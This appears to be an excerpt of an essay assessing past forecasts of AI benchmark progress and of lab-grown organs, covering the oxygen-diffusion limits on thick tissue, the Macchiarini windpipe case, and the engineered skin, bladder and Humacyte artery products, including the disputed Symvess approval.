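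| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The figures in the first three rows are most naturally read as the chances each group gave of a score at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50 percent. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters were much further below than the experts. The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no outcome, so its forecasts can be given Brier scores. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible score.

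The superforecasters erred partly because they had not followed the news. In the first stage of the tournament, they put the top of their range for MATH in 2024 at 55 percent. Minerva had reached 50.3 percent at about the time they answered, and Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to predict it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably after discussion with the experts, who may simply have heard of the result sooner.

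This advantage did not extend to the whole tournament, where experts were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions in their fields. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

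The same people made the opposite error about energy technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so their forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Because one tournament collected the AI and energy forecasts in the same months, general optimism or pessimism about technology can't explain the difference. These forecasters underestimated software and overestimated industrial equipment, which fits the popular rule about computers and biology. However, hydrogen plants are a different technology from lab-grown tissue, and only a few of the resolved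 questions cover each subject.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At least one close observer again underestimated AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions its writer had made in mid-January. One, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete, already looked too conservative by early March. Another was that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That prediction also seemed to have failed by the summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, but on a second look the writer found the case less clear.

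Some bolder forecasts overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* collected many of them, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it rated mostly false. Another commentator gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. None of the models did, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have scored. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, defining AGI as a program that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* rated his prediction false.

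Such statements often come from people with companies to promote, and lists of famous predictions tend to favour extreme ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a steadier record because each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Its editors graded the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 themselves, and judged that 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early, so the misses do not show that the editors generally overestimated progress.

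The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every few months. The fifth round, published on February 23, 2026, included the superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the Institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full results did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the question.

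### Objections to the record on benchmarks

Leaked questions may have inflated the MATH and MMLU scores, as critics often argue, but the underlying improvement was real. Both tests are public, and a model trained on much of the internet may have read the problems and their answers. Steinhardt's contest excluded systems that their developers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One method improved the 2023 MATH score by about ten points but did not count because it had used forbidden data. Accidental leaks are much harder to rule out, but they can't explain the Olympiad result, because the organisers write new problems each year and the 2025 problems did not exist when the models were trained.

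Flawed questions, by contrast, usually lower scores, because a model that solves a problem correctly loses a point if the official answer is wrong. Such errors limit the top scores and would make progress look slower, unless a model has memorised the wrong answers. Leaks and flaws affect what we can conclude about a model's ability, but the forecasters were predicting the official score, so a forecast of 12.7 percent was still far below the result of 50.3 percent.

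The small number of questions is a more serious weakness. If Steinhardt's forecasters had set their 90 percent ranges correctly and the four benchmarks were independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside the ranges would have been about 5 percent. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so the same improvements raise both scores. If the forecasts for these two always miss together, the chance rises to about 11 percent, which is not very unusual. The tournament's four AI questions have the same problem, and three of them overlap with Steinhardt's in subject or use the same test. All these forecasts missed one event, the sudden improvement of language models from 2022, so they are strong evidence that forecasters did not expect it but much weaker evidence that people who forecast AI always underestimate its progress.

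High scores are also weak evidence that a system can do a job, as Bean and colleagues found with medical advice. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to be able to handle telephone banking as well as human staff, without annoying customers more, in 2024, and to write a good history essay in 2026. Machines could write the essay about three years early, but many bank customers still ask to speak to a person.

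## Forecasts of lab-grown and printed whole organs

People who forecast AI's exam scores could check their forecasts against a new record every year, but nobody publishes a yearly score for how close laboratories are to making a working heart. People who have predicted when one would arrive since the 1990s have therefore had little to check their forecasts against except the dates they had predicted.

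### The ten-year heart

In 1998 Michael Sefton, a chemical engineer at the University of Toronto, challenged other tissue engineers to build a working human heart within ten years. He led the Living Implants from Engineering (LIFE) initiative, an international group that hoped to rival the Human Genome Project in scale, at an expected cost of about $5 billion. Sefton told Moore (2004), in *Twenty Years to a Whole New Heart*, that the idea had come to him in a dream, and that the surgeons in the group ruled out only the brain and found it hard to agree which other organ mattered most.

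Under the plan, each laboratory would work on one part of the heart. Sefton complained in The Scientist's *'Heart in a Box'* that researchers were duplicating one another's experiments "and making the same mistakes." The members had to decide whether to use natural or synthetic scaffolds and how to control the growth of blood vessels. They also had to find money and agree on who would own the results. Supporters argued that the intermediate steps, such as a patch of heart muscle, would help patients even if no one ever built a whole heart.

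LIFE never raised the $5 billion. By early 2003 it had little funding, and its members mainly met to share findings. A separate American project to grow patches of heart muscle had won $10 million over five years from the National Institutes of Health, one five-hundredth of Sefton's figure.

Sefton then gave several new dates in quick succession. In 2004 he admitted in Scientific American's *Body Building* that the original deadline had been naive.

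| When he spoke | What he expected | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A working human heart within 10 years | 2008 | Too early by at least 18 years |
| February 2003 | A crude heart, not fit for a patient, within 10 years | 2013 | Depends on what counts |
| February 2003 | A patient receives a grown heart in about 25 years | 2028 | Open |
| December 2003 | An engineered human heart in about 20 years | 2023 | Too early by at least 3 years |
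| 2004 | At least another 10 to 20 years | 2014–2024 | Too early by at least 2 years |

The last verdict is slightly harsh, because "at least" makes the forecast a lower limit, which taken literally can't be too early. But people who hear "another 10 to 20 years" plan for a heart in 10 to 20 years. Read that way, the forecast was at least 12 years too early at the near end of the range and at least two years too early at the far end.

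Sefton's forecast of a crude heart by 2013 is the hardest to score. In 2008 researchers in Minnesota stripped the cells from a rat's heart, put new cells into what remained and got it to beat weakly. That could count as a crude heart, but Sefton was talking about a project to build a human one.

Within five years, Sefton moved his date for a heart from 2008 to 2028. He also conceded that he had meant the first date partly to catch the public's attention. That date therefore resembles a company's promise more than a considered estimate, although he was seeking money for research and had no product to sell.

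The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *2020*, written between 2003 and early 2009, made a similar appeal for funds, proposing a federal programme for regenerative medicine. If the programme got enough money, the department expected better skin, cartilage and bone in five years, patches for damaged organs in ten, and "an entire heart or lung" in twenty. It warned that the same progress could take 40 to 50 years without the programme.

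The twenty-year forecast, which falls between 2023 and 2029, depended on a programme that the government didn't create in the form proposed, so it was never properly tested. The alternative forecast of 40 to 50 years points to somewhere between 2043 and 2059 and is still open. The department was also asking for the money on which its earlier date depended, so it could blame Congress if the heart came late, even if the biology was the cause.

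### How far oxygen can reach

Sefton told Moore and Scientific American that the main difficulty was supplying blood to thick tissue.

Imagine a flat slab of tissue with oxygen-rich liquid on top and a sealed surface underneath. *Long-term viability and function of transplanted islets macroencapsulated at high density* uses the same arrangement for insulin-producing cells that get their oxygen from a gas chamber on one side. Oxygen spreads into the slab by diffusion, the random movement of molecules from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce, and the cells use it up on the way. Once conditions are steady, each thin slice of tissue takes in exactly as much oxygen as its cells consume:

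D × (d²c/dx²) = Q

Here c is the oxygen concentration at depth x, D measures how fast oxygen diffuses, and Q is the amount that each cubic metre of tissue consumes per second. The concentration at the top surface is C, and no oxygen passes through the bottom, at depth L. With those two conditions, the solution is:

c(x) = C − (Q/D) × (Lx − x²/2)

At the bottom of the slab, x equals L and the concentration is C − QL²/2D. The thickest slab that can stay alive throughout is the one in which this concentration has just fallen to zero, which gives:

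L = √(2DC/Q)

*Oxygen Consumption Characteristics in 3D Constructs Depend on Cell Density* (Magliaro, Mattei and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.2 mol/m³ as the oxygen concentration in a liquid culture exposed to air. For the diffusion coefficient D, *Photobiomodulation in 3D tissue engineering* reports values between 0.24 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s in various biological materials and 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s in water, so 2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s is reasonable but generous.

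Q is the least certain of the three because it depends on how many cells there are and how active they are. Magliaro and colleagues give a usual range of 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ moles per cell per second. If 200 million cells fill each cubic centimetre, which is roughly as crowded as a solid organ, and each consumes oxygen at the top of that range, Q is 0.02 mol/m³/s. The depth is then:

L = √(2 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.2 / 0.02) = 0.0002 m, or 0.2 mm

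This matches the limit of about 0.2 mm that Magliaro and colleagues cite for cell-rich tissue, such as liver or muscle. Scientific American put the limit at a few hundredths of a millimetre, while *The Concept of the Optimal Bioscaffold* allows up to 1 mm in ideal conditions. Cell density can explain much of the disagreement. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to values that Magliaro and colleagues measured in gels containing liver-cancer cells, with the same surface concentration of 0.2 mol/m³.

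| Tissue | Cells per cubic centimetre | D (m²/s) | Q (mol/m³/s) | Greatest living depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, very active tissue | 200 million | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 0.2 mm |
| Densest gel tested | 5 million | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00013 | 1.7 mm |
| Sparsest gel tested | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.000061 | 2.8 mm |

Researchers can grow thicker tissue by using fewer cells, but an organ with a fortieth of the normal number of cells could not function.

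The formula assumes that cells consume oxygen at a constant rate until none is left, but Magliaro and colleagues found that consumption slows as oxygen runs short. They also found that each cell used less oxygen in crowded gels. If all 200 million cells consumed oxygen at the lower rate measured in the densest gel, the limit would be about 0.4 mm instead of 0.2 mm.

A correction of that size would not help with a heart, whose muscular wall is up to 2 cm thick. Oxygen entering from both sides would keep a layer 0.2 mm deep alive on each side, or 2 percent of the wall in total. Replacing air with pure oxygen would make the surface concentration five times higher, but the depth would increase only about 2.2 times, because it grows with the square root of the concentration. Magliaro and colleagues add that extra oxygen can produce molecules that poison the cells.

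Thick tissue therefore needs vessels close to every cell. If no cell may be more than 0.2 mm from a vessel, the vessels can be at most about 0.4 mm apart, and a cube of tissue 1 cm wide needs at least 25 × 25, or 625, parallel channels. Under the looser limit of 1 mm, 25 channels would be enough.

Straight channels that are drilled or printed need a living lining, because blood clots in bare ones. They also have to join into larger vessels that a surgeon can stitch to the patient's own. Chiara Ghezzi, a biomedical engineer at Tufts University, told Upworthy Science for *Where Are the Lab-Grown Replacement Organs?* that researchers had trouble getting from capillaries to vessels of that size.

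Researchers have also tried letting the body supply the blood vessels. A team in Tokyo stacked four thin sheets of rat heart cells and implanted them under the skin of other rats. Six months later the tissue was beating and vessels had grown into it. Hoffman, Khademhosseini and Langer report in *Chasing the Paradigm* (2019) that early liver implants also relied on vessels growing in from the body, and that this worked in animals but not for larger structures for people. The middle of a large implant can die before the new vessels reach it.

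The problem remained in 2026. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids*, a review from May, reports that oxygen reaches a few tenths of a millimetre into these miniature tissues. *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue*, published in June, still addressed basic questions about how to lay out the channels.

### What an organ needs besides vessels

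A forecaster in 1998 who correctly predicted when vascularisation would be solved would still have been too optimistic about the heart, because several other problems also had to be solved.

One difficulty is getting the cells. A heart contains hundreds of billions of them, and adult heart muscle cells hardly divide. Anthony Atala, a surgeon and tissue engineer at Wake Forest University, pointed out in Science News' *Body Builders* that doctors can't safely cut a piece from a failing heart to grow a new one. Stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell, offer another source. In 2007 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka showed how to make such cells from an adult's skin, which Sefton could not have relied on in 1998. But stem cells bring a risk of tumours, and researchers must turn them into the right types of cell, about thirty for a kidney, in the right places.

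An organ's parts must also work together. Some organs need nerves for this, and the heart needs tissue that carries electrical signals, because a heart that contracts out of rhythm can kill the patient. The 2022 review *Is a Bioengineered Heart From Recipient Tissues the Answer* reported that laboratories had not yet reproduced this tissue.

The organ must then be manufactured and tested in trials. Hoffman and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires large late-stage trials of such products, and that the cost of these trials has kept many technologies off the market. A heart that worked in an animal tomorrow would still be years from general use.

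If these steps must all succeed, a forecast based only on the most visible obstacle will tend to be too early. For example, if an organ needs five independent advances, each with an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A researcher who felt fairly confident about every step could sincerely expect the organ in ten years, even though that forecast would have a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

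### A windpipe as proof of concept

A writer who posted on Science 2.0 forecast in *The Wired World in 2013*, an annual magazine of predictions, that scientists would create one of the five major organs in 2013. The writer's main evidence was that surgeons had already transplanted a windpipe made with a patient's own stem cells, and that the patient soon had a normal cough reflex. The writer admitted that a windpipe is small and roughly a tube, while lungs and kidneys are much more complicated, but took the operation as proof that the approach worked.

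The Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini performed the best-known operations of this kind. In Barcelona in 2008, he and his colleagues gave a woman part of a donor's windpipe that they had stripped of its cells and covered with her own. From 2011, at the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, he implanted plastic windpipes seeded with cells from patients' bone marrow. Leading medical journals published reports of early success. As late as 2015, *Stem cell therapy and tissue engineering for correction of congenital heart disease*, a review for specialists, cited his work as a successful repair of a complex organ.

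All three patients who received plastic windpipes in Stockholm died. Macchiarini's university, the Karolinska Institute, dismissed him in 2016. In 2023 a Swedish appeal court convicted him of gross assault against the three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He denied committing any crime.

A forecaster in 2012 could hardly have known this, and it was reasonable to trust results in a leading journal. It was less reasonable to infer so much from a few weeks of good health. A cough reflex soon after surgery doesn't show that cells have colonised the implant, or that it will last. Even if every windpipe had succeeded, success with a thin-walled tube would have been little evidence that anyone could supply blood to the inside of a liver.

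No lab-grown major organ appeared in 2013. Early in 2014, researchers in Texas announced that they had grown a human lung, and the Science 2.0 writer claimed to have missed by only two months. The team had taken lungs from children killed in accidents, stripped one down to its framework of collagen and elastin, and grown cells on it for five weeks in a tank. But the writer conceded that there was no sign the lung would work. The forecast was two months too early if "created" means making something with the shape and cells of a lung, but at least 13 years too early if it means making an organ that can keep someone alive.

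The post added a new forecast that tests in people could begin in 10 to 12 years, between 2024 and 2026. No such test is known to have begun.

### Later forecasts, a prize and the current targets

Forecasters on Metaculus, who gave a probability, did better. *Will lab-grown complex vital organs be used successfully in humans before 2025?* (2018) attracted 239 forecasters over six years and resolved as "No". The community's final forecast was 1 percent, for a Brier score of 0.0001, but by then it was clear that no such organ was close to being used successfully in humans.

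The community's score over the life of the question, 58.4, is more informative. Metaculus calculates this score as 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and complete confidence in the right answer earns 100. A constant forecast of 75 percent for "No" would have earned 58.5. The forecasters therefore probably thought for much of the period that the organ had a fair chance, perhaps around one in four, and grew more doubtful as the deadline approached.

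People who work in the field were more hopeful, although they were looking further ahead. Mota, Maciel Braga and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published papers on tissue engineering, in 2018 and again in 2020, for *Future of Bioprinted Tissues and Organs* (2022). They asked whether bioprinting would lead to fully functional tissues and organs, made on demand from a patient's own cells.

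| Answer | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely before 2038 | 55.4% | 59.5% |
| Likely after 2038 | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| Unlikely | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Don't know | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The change between the two years was too small to rule out chance. But respondents to a separate question became less confident about working blood vessels, the main obstacle to making organs. The share who expected printed tissues and organs with such vessels before 2038 fell from 70 to 66 percent, the only statistically significant change in the survey.

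Only about 4 percent of the people contacted took part in the survey, and around 60 percent of respondents claimed "some" rather than "good" knowledge of bioprinting. The question also combined tissues and organs, so one person may have been thinking of skin and another of kidneys. Mota and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their summary that, according to the survey, the organ shortage would be solved within two decades. They did not ask respondents about the shortage, and about four in ten did not expect organs on demand by 2038.

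NASA's Vascular Tissue Challenge, announced in 2016, set a much clearer criterion. It offered $500,000 in prizes for human organ tissue more than 1 cm thick that survived and functioned in a laboratory for 30 days. In 2021 two teams from Wake Forest won first and second place with printed liver tissue. The Department of Health and Human Services had hoped for tissues with "their own complete vascular circulation" within ten years, by 2019 at the latest. Even if the winning tissue counts, it came at least two years late. The prize also required far less than a whole organ, since an adult's liver has about 1,500 times the volume of a one-centimetre cube.

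United Therapeutics, an American drug company, has the most ambitious commercial target. In 2022 it presented a printed lung scaffold, made with the printer manufacturer 3D Systems, and said it aimed to have such lungs in human trials in less than five years. The scaffold had thousands of kilometres of fine channels but no living cells. The target is only for the start of a trial, and its deadline of mid-2027 has not yet passed.

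ARPA-H, the US health research agency, is paying for several attempts. Myers (2023) reported that a team at Stanford University had received $26.3 million to print a working human heart and implant it in a living pig by September 2028. Mark Skylar-Scott, one of the team's leaders, called this "truly a moonshot effort" but thought the raw ingredients were now in place. The budget is about 0.5% of what LIFE wanted, and the goal is more modest because the recipient is an animal. The team's deadline is 20 years after the first date Sefton gave for a human heart.

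ARPA-H supports the Carnegie Mellon team's work on the liver, which aims for first trials around 2031. It also supports a group led by the Wyss Institute at Harvard, which plans to combine printing with engineered vessels to make a graft for patients whose livers are failing. About ten years after Wake Forest's work on bladders made headlines in 2006, Shay Soker, a professor there, told Upworthy Science that a liver could take another 20 to 25 years, or until about 2040. He and the Carnegie Mellon team could both be right, because the team's date is only for a first trial.

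None of the Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Soker or survey dates has passed yet, nor has Sefton's 2028. Of the dated forecasts of a working whole organ, including BT's, every one that can be scored was too early. Any deadline that has passed must count as a miss while no such organ exists, but the earliest passed 18 years ago, so at least the people who chose near dates were too optimistic.

### Organs from pigs

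Surgeons have meanwhile turned to pigs as another source of organs. In January 2022 a team in Maryland transplanted a heart from a genetically altered pig into a man, who lived for about two months. A living patient in Boston received a pig's kidney in March 2024, and US regulators cleared formal trials of pig kidneys in 2025. The organs given to the first recipients lasted weeks or months.

Pig organs avoid the oxygen problem because an animal grows its own vessels as it develops. The difficulty is stopping the patient's immune system from attacking the organ, so breeders alter the pig's genes. United Therapeutics is working on both approaches, and its subsidiary bred the pig whose heart went to the Maryland patient.

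Whether these operations fulfil a forecast depends on its wording. Sefton promised a heart engineered from cells, so a pig's heart does not count. The Metaculus question specified lab-grown organs and resolved as "No", although two kinds of pig organ had been transplanted into patients by then. But RAND's panel forecast new organs "through transplanting or prosthesis", which would include animal organs.

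Some experiments fall between the two. Scientific American described how Atala and Robert Lanza, a stem-cell researcher, took kidney cells from a cloned cow fetus and implanted them in the cow it was cloned from. The cells grew into small kidney-like organs that produced a urine-like liquid. If someone did the same with human cells in a pig, people could reasonably disagree about whether the kidney was lab-grown.

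For a forecaster interested in the organ shortage, any source that works counts, so pig organs could fulfill some of the old hopes while the forecasts of grown organs remain wrong. Pig organs could also delay grown organs further, because a reliable supply would weaken the case for paying to print organs.

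## Engineered skin, bladders and blood vessels

Some simpler tissues did reach patients. US regulators approved a living skin substitute in 1998, surgeons began implanting engineered bladder tissue in 1999, and US regulators approved a laboratory-grown artery in 2024. But the companies behind the skin and the bladders went bankrupt, and the artery's maker still spends far more than it earns. A forecast could therefore correctly predict that any of these tissues would be grown in a laboratory but still be wrong about its use in hospitals or its sales.

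### Why thin and hollow tissues came first

Skin is a thin sheet, and bladders and arteries have thin walls around a hollow space, so oxygen does not have far to travel. Thicker tissue may die after surgery even if researchers have grown it with its own vessels, because those vessels do not join up with the patient's fast enough, according to Andrea O'Connor, a biomedical engineer at the University of Melbourne, in the World Economic Forum's *30 years of tissue engineering, what has been achieved?* A thin sheet can survive for a while on what seeps in from the tissue next to it. Cartilage, which has no blood vessels even in a healthy knee, is another early success for a similar reason.

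The approved products also needed little from their cells after surgery. Hoffman and colleagues describe TransCyte, a burn covering approved in 1997, whose makers grew skin cells on a nylon mesh and then froze it. The cells died, but the proteins they had deposited still helped the wound. Later skin products contained living cells, which helped chronic wounds heal by releasing growth factors. The artery approved in 2024 contains no cells because its maker washes them out. An engineered bladder needs living muscle that keeps working for years, and US regulators have not approved one.

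### Skin

Eugene Bell, a biologist at MIT, reported in 1981 that his team had made a full-thickness skin substitute from rat cells and collagen and successfully grafted it onto rats. He later founded the company Organogenesis. Its product, Apligraf, carries two types of human skin cell on a collagen base. In 1998, 17 years after Bell's report, the FDA approved it for leg ulcers caused by poorly working veins.

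Advanced Tissue Sciences, a Californian company, made TransCyte and a living product called Dermagraft, which holds skin cells on a mesh that dissolves. In 1998 the FDA declined to approve Dermagraft and asked for another trial. In that trial, about 30 percent of diabetic foot ulcers treated with Dermagraft healed within 12 weeks, compared with 18 percent under ordinary care. The FDA approved Dermagraft in 2001.

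According to Hoffman and colleagues, Apligraf and Dermagraft were the first approved living-cell products that companies could manufacture in quantity. One bank of donor cells, tested for diseases, could supply many patients. The technical and medical problems had been solved well enough for sale, but Advanced Tissue Sciences, which made Dermagraft and had raised more than $300 million, filed for bankruptcy in 2002, the year after the product's approval, and then closed. Organogenesis, which made Apligraf, went bankrupt in the same year but recovered.

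The company that first made Dermagraft went out of business, but the product survived. The drug company Shire paid $750 million in 2011 for the business then producing it, and Organogenesis took over Dermagraft in 2014. Someone who predicted in the early 1990s that engineered skin would be on sale by 2000 would have been right, but could still have lost money by investing in Dermagraft's original maker.

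The large market figures of the period measured the cost of illness rather than sales. Langer and Vacanti's 1993 review put the cost of organ failure and tissue loss in the United States at more than $400 billion a year. That figure indicates how much illness a new field might treat, but not what hospitals would pay for a dressing that heals about 12 more foot ulcers in every 100.

### Bladders

In 1999, Anthony Atala's group reported that bladders grown from dogs' own cells had worked in the animals for months, and that year it implanted the first engineered bladder tissue in a patient. In *The Lancet* in 2006, the group described seven patients aged 4 to 19 whose spina bifida, a defect of the spine, had left their bladders stiff and under high pressure. The team took a small sample of each patient's bladder, grew muscle and lining cells from it, and put them on a bladder-shaped scaffold.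 About seven weeks after taking the sample, surgeons stitched the new tissue to the patient's existing bladder.

Newspapers reported these bladders as the first laboratory-grown organs, although the operation enlarged the patient's bladder rather than replacing it. The team followed the patients for almost four years on average. The best results came when surgeons wrapped the new tissue in the omentum, a fold of fat in the abdomen with a rich blood supply, which suggests that even a thin bladder wall needed an extra source of blood. The study had seven patients, not all of whom had the same version of the operation, and no comparison group, so it could show that the method was possible but not how well it worked.

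Tengion, a company set up to develop Atala's method, sponsored a trial in ten children and young people with spina bifida, and the results appeared in 2014. The patients' bladders did not hold significantly more or become significantly less stiff, and four patients had serious complications, including blocked bowels and ruptured bladders. The investigators concluded that, because of these complications, the method did not meet an acceptable standard of safety. Tengion filed for bankruptcy in December 2014.

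A trial of ten people could have missed a modest benefit, but the number of serious complications made a larger trial hard to justify. In *Perspectives on Recent Developments and Directions in Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine* (2024), Annabi, Cosgriff-Hernandez and Weiss listed bladders among the engineered organs for children that had shown promise in preclinical trials, the stage before tests in people. They described bladders this way eighteen years after the *Lancet* reported that patients had received them. In 2006 it was reasonable to expect the bladder to be approved before Laura Niklason's artery, which no patient had yet received.

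### Arteries, from pigs to patients

As a young doctor in Boston in the 1990s, Niklason watched heart surgeons cut veins out of patients' legs to bypass blocked arteries, and wondered whether she could grow replacements. Nautilus' *This Iconoclast Injected Life Into Artificial Body Parts* recounts how she joined Langer's laboratory at MIT to try. Most researchers were then looking for the right mix of chemicals to make cells form tissue. Niklason thought arteries also needed the regular stretching they get from a heartbeat.

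She put muscle cells from a pig's artery on a tube of biodegradable polymer and pumped liquid through it in pulses. Over about eight weeks, the cells multiplied and laid down collagen while the polymer broke down. She then added the cells that line an artery and discourage clotting, and surgeons implanted the finished vessels in the pigs that had supplied the cells. The paper, *Functional arteries grown in vitro* (1999), reports that similar vessels made from cow cells withstood pressures above 2,000 millimetres of mercury, more than 16 times the normal peak in a person's arteries. X-ray images showed that the vessels implanted in pigs were still open up to 24 days after surgery.

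Niklason told CBS News in *New Arteries Grown In The Lab* that the pig arteries were "indistinguishable from the native structure". But MIT News' *Bioengineered arteries grown in lab shown to work in animals* reported that she and Langer thought use around human hearts was "still a long way off", because human muscle cells were much harder to grow.

Soon afterwards, at a conference for science reporters in Atlanta, Niklason was asked when patients could count on such vessels. Duke Health's *Pig Cells Lead the Way of Artificial Blood Vessel Engineering* quotes her answer: "I'm telling everybody 10 to 20 years." She also listed the unsolved problems: clots sometimes formed around the fourth week, the vessels needed to be stronger, nobody could store a finished artery well, and cells from a sick 75-year-old might not behave like those of a healthy young pig.

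Adult human artery cells stopped dividing before they had made a vessel, a problem that took years to solve. In June 2003, Niklason's group and a cancer laboratory at Duke University got round it by making the cells divide indefinitely, according to HealthDay's *Human Arteries Engineered in Lab* (2003). Duke Health's *"Immortalized" Cells Enable Researchers to Grow Human Arteries* explains that the ends of a cell's chromosomes wear away each time it divides, which normally limits how many times it can divide. The group later grew vessels from the cells of four elderly men with heart disease.

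Niklason and two colleagues founded Humacyte in 2004 to sell the vessels. Patients' own cells still tended to produce weak vessels, so the company switched to cells from organ donors. Because a patient's immune system would attack a donor's cells, Humacyte washed the cells out once they had built the vessel's wall. Niklason admitted that growing an artery and then removing its cells "seemed very counter-productive", but it also meant the vessels could be stored in a refrigerator. Pigs and dogs rejected the human material, so the team turned to baboons. In the first baboon study, vessels stayed open in five of eight animals.

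By 2013 patients in Poland and the United States were receiving Humacyte's vessels in trials. A different product had reached patients earlier. DAIC's *First Patients Receive Lab-Grown Blood Vessels From Donor Cells* (2011) described vessels grown from sheets of donated skin cells that "could soon" improve dialysis. After an operation at Duke, Niklason told Duke Today (2013) that the work was "a paradigm shift". The article's writer imagined hospitals storing all sorts of grown tissues and organs on a shelf, but gave no date.

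A Nautilus article, which the Genetic Literacy Project reposted in April 2014 as *Replacement arteries working in human patients*, predicted that the vessels would be on the market by 2017 if they succeeded in trials. It reported that more than 500,000 operations a year might use them, and Niklason estimated the market at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### The trial and the dispute over approval

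The FDA approved the vessel, under the name Symvess, on December 19, 2024. The approval covers adults with an injured artery in an arm or leg who may soon lose the limb and have no suitable vein of their own. Symvess is 42 cm long and 6 mm wide, and a surgeon cuts it to length.

*Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Hong, 2024) sets out the FDA's reasons. In the main trial, 71 injured patients received the vessel, 54 of them in a limb. Thirty days later, blood was flowing without further treatment in 36 of the 54 (67 percent). Including vessels that surgeons had reopened raises the count to 39 (72 percent). Thirteen of the 54 had no usable 30-day scan, for reasons such as death or amputation, and the FDA counted them all as failures. Leaving them out would raise the first figure to 36 of 41 (88 percent), but it would make the vessel look more effective than it was, because some of those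 patients may have lost a limb when the vessel failed.

Surgeons amputated the treated limb of five patients within 30 days and of three more by the end of the study. Of all 71 patients, seven (10 percent) had serious bleeding because the vessel tore or came apart at the stitches, and one of them died. With so few patients, the true rate of such bleeding could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 19 percent. The FDA put a prominent warning on the label and ordered Humacyte to follow at least 100 more patients in a study that runs until 2030.

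The trial's main weakness was that it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether Symvess worked better in people than the synthetic tubes surgeons can use when they cannot use a patient's vein. Humacyte had compared the two in pigs, and after four weeks 14 of 15 grown vessels were still open, compared with 12 of 17 synthetic ones. Doctors in Ukraine also used Symvess on 16 wounded patients, and 15 of the vessels were open after 30 days, but the researchers collected those results afterwards and had no comparison group either.

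In March 2025 The New York Times reported that FDA scientists had warned against the product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA green-lit company's blood vessel despite staff concerns*. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *FDA Approval of Bioengineered Blood Vessels Raises Concerns about Expedited Medical Reviews* (2025) quoted a clinical review's warning of "catastrophic, life-threatening failures". The article described the approval as accelerated, a route that accepts weaker early evidence, but Hong had recommended traditional approval.

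Robert Lee, a surgeon who had spent ten years at the FDA and advised on the application, told Bloomberg Law that managors had pressed reviewers to approve Symvess. He had asked for a public meeting of outside experts. Hong wrote that the application had raised no concerns that would have benefited from such a meeting, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's account. The FDA did consult three government surgeons individually. By April 2025, two academics at Northeastern University had petitioned the FDA to revoke the approval (Northeastern Global News, 2025). Symvess was still on sale in November 2026.

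The company itself gave a much more favourable account, reporting that three years of follow-up had shown no deaths, amputations or mechanical failures "attributed to Symvess" (Humacyte, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the FDA's figures, because the company described only the 54 limb patients and excluded failures that it blamed on something else. The long-term evidence is also thin, because 37 of the 54 had died, dropped out, or lost the vessel or the limb by the end of the three years.

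The evidence for use in dialysis is stronger because it comes from a randomized trial. Patients on dialysis need a blood vessel that can withstand repeated needle punctures, and surgeons usually make one by joining an artery to a vein. Humacyte (2026) assigned women to either this operation or the grown vessel. Among the first 80 to complete a year, those with the grown vessel averaged 220 days without a catheter, compared with 129 for those who had the standard operation. These are interim figures from the manufacturer.

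### Making, proving and selling

Humacyte's artery shows how three separate delays add up. The time in the table starts from the pig experiment, but Niklason had started work several years earlier.

| Stage | Began | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a vessel fit to test in people | April 1999 | 2013 | About 14 years |
| Proving it safe and effective enough for approval | 2013 | December 2024 | About 11 years |
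| Selling it at a profit | December 2024 | Not reached by November 2026 | Almost 2 years so far |

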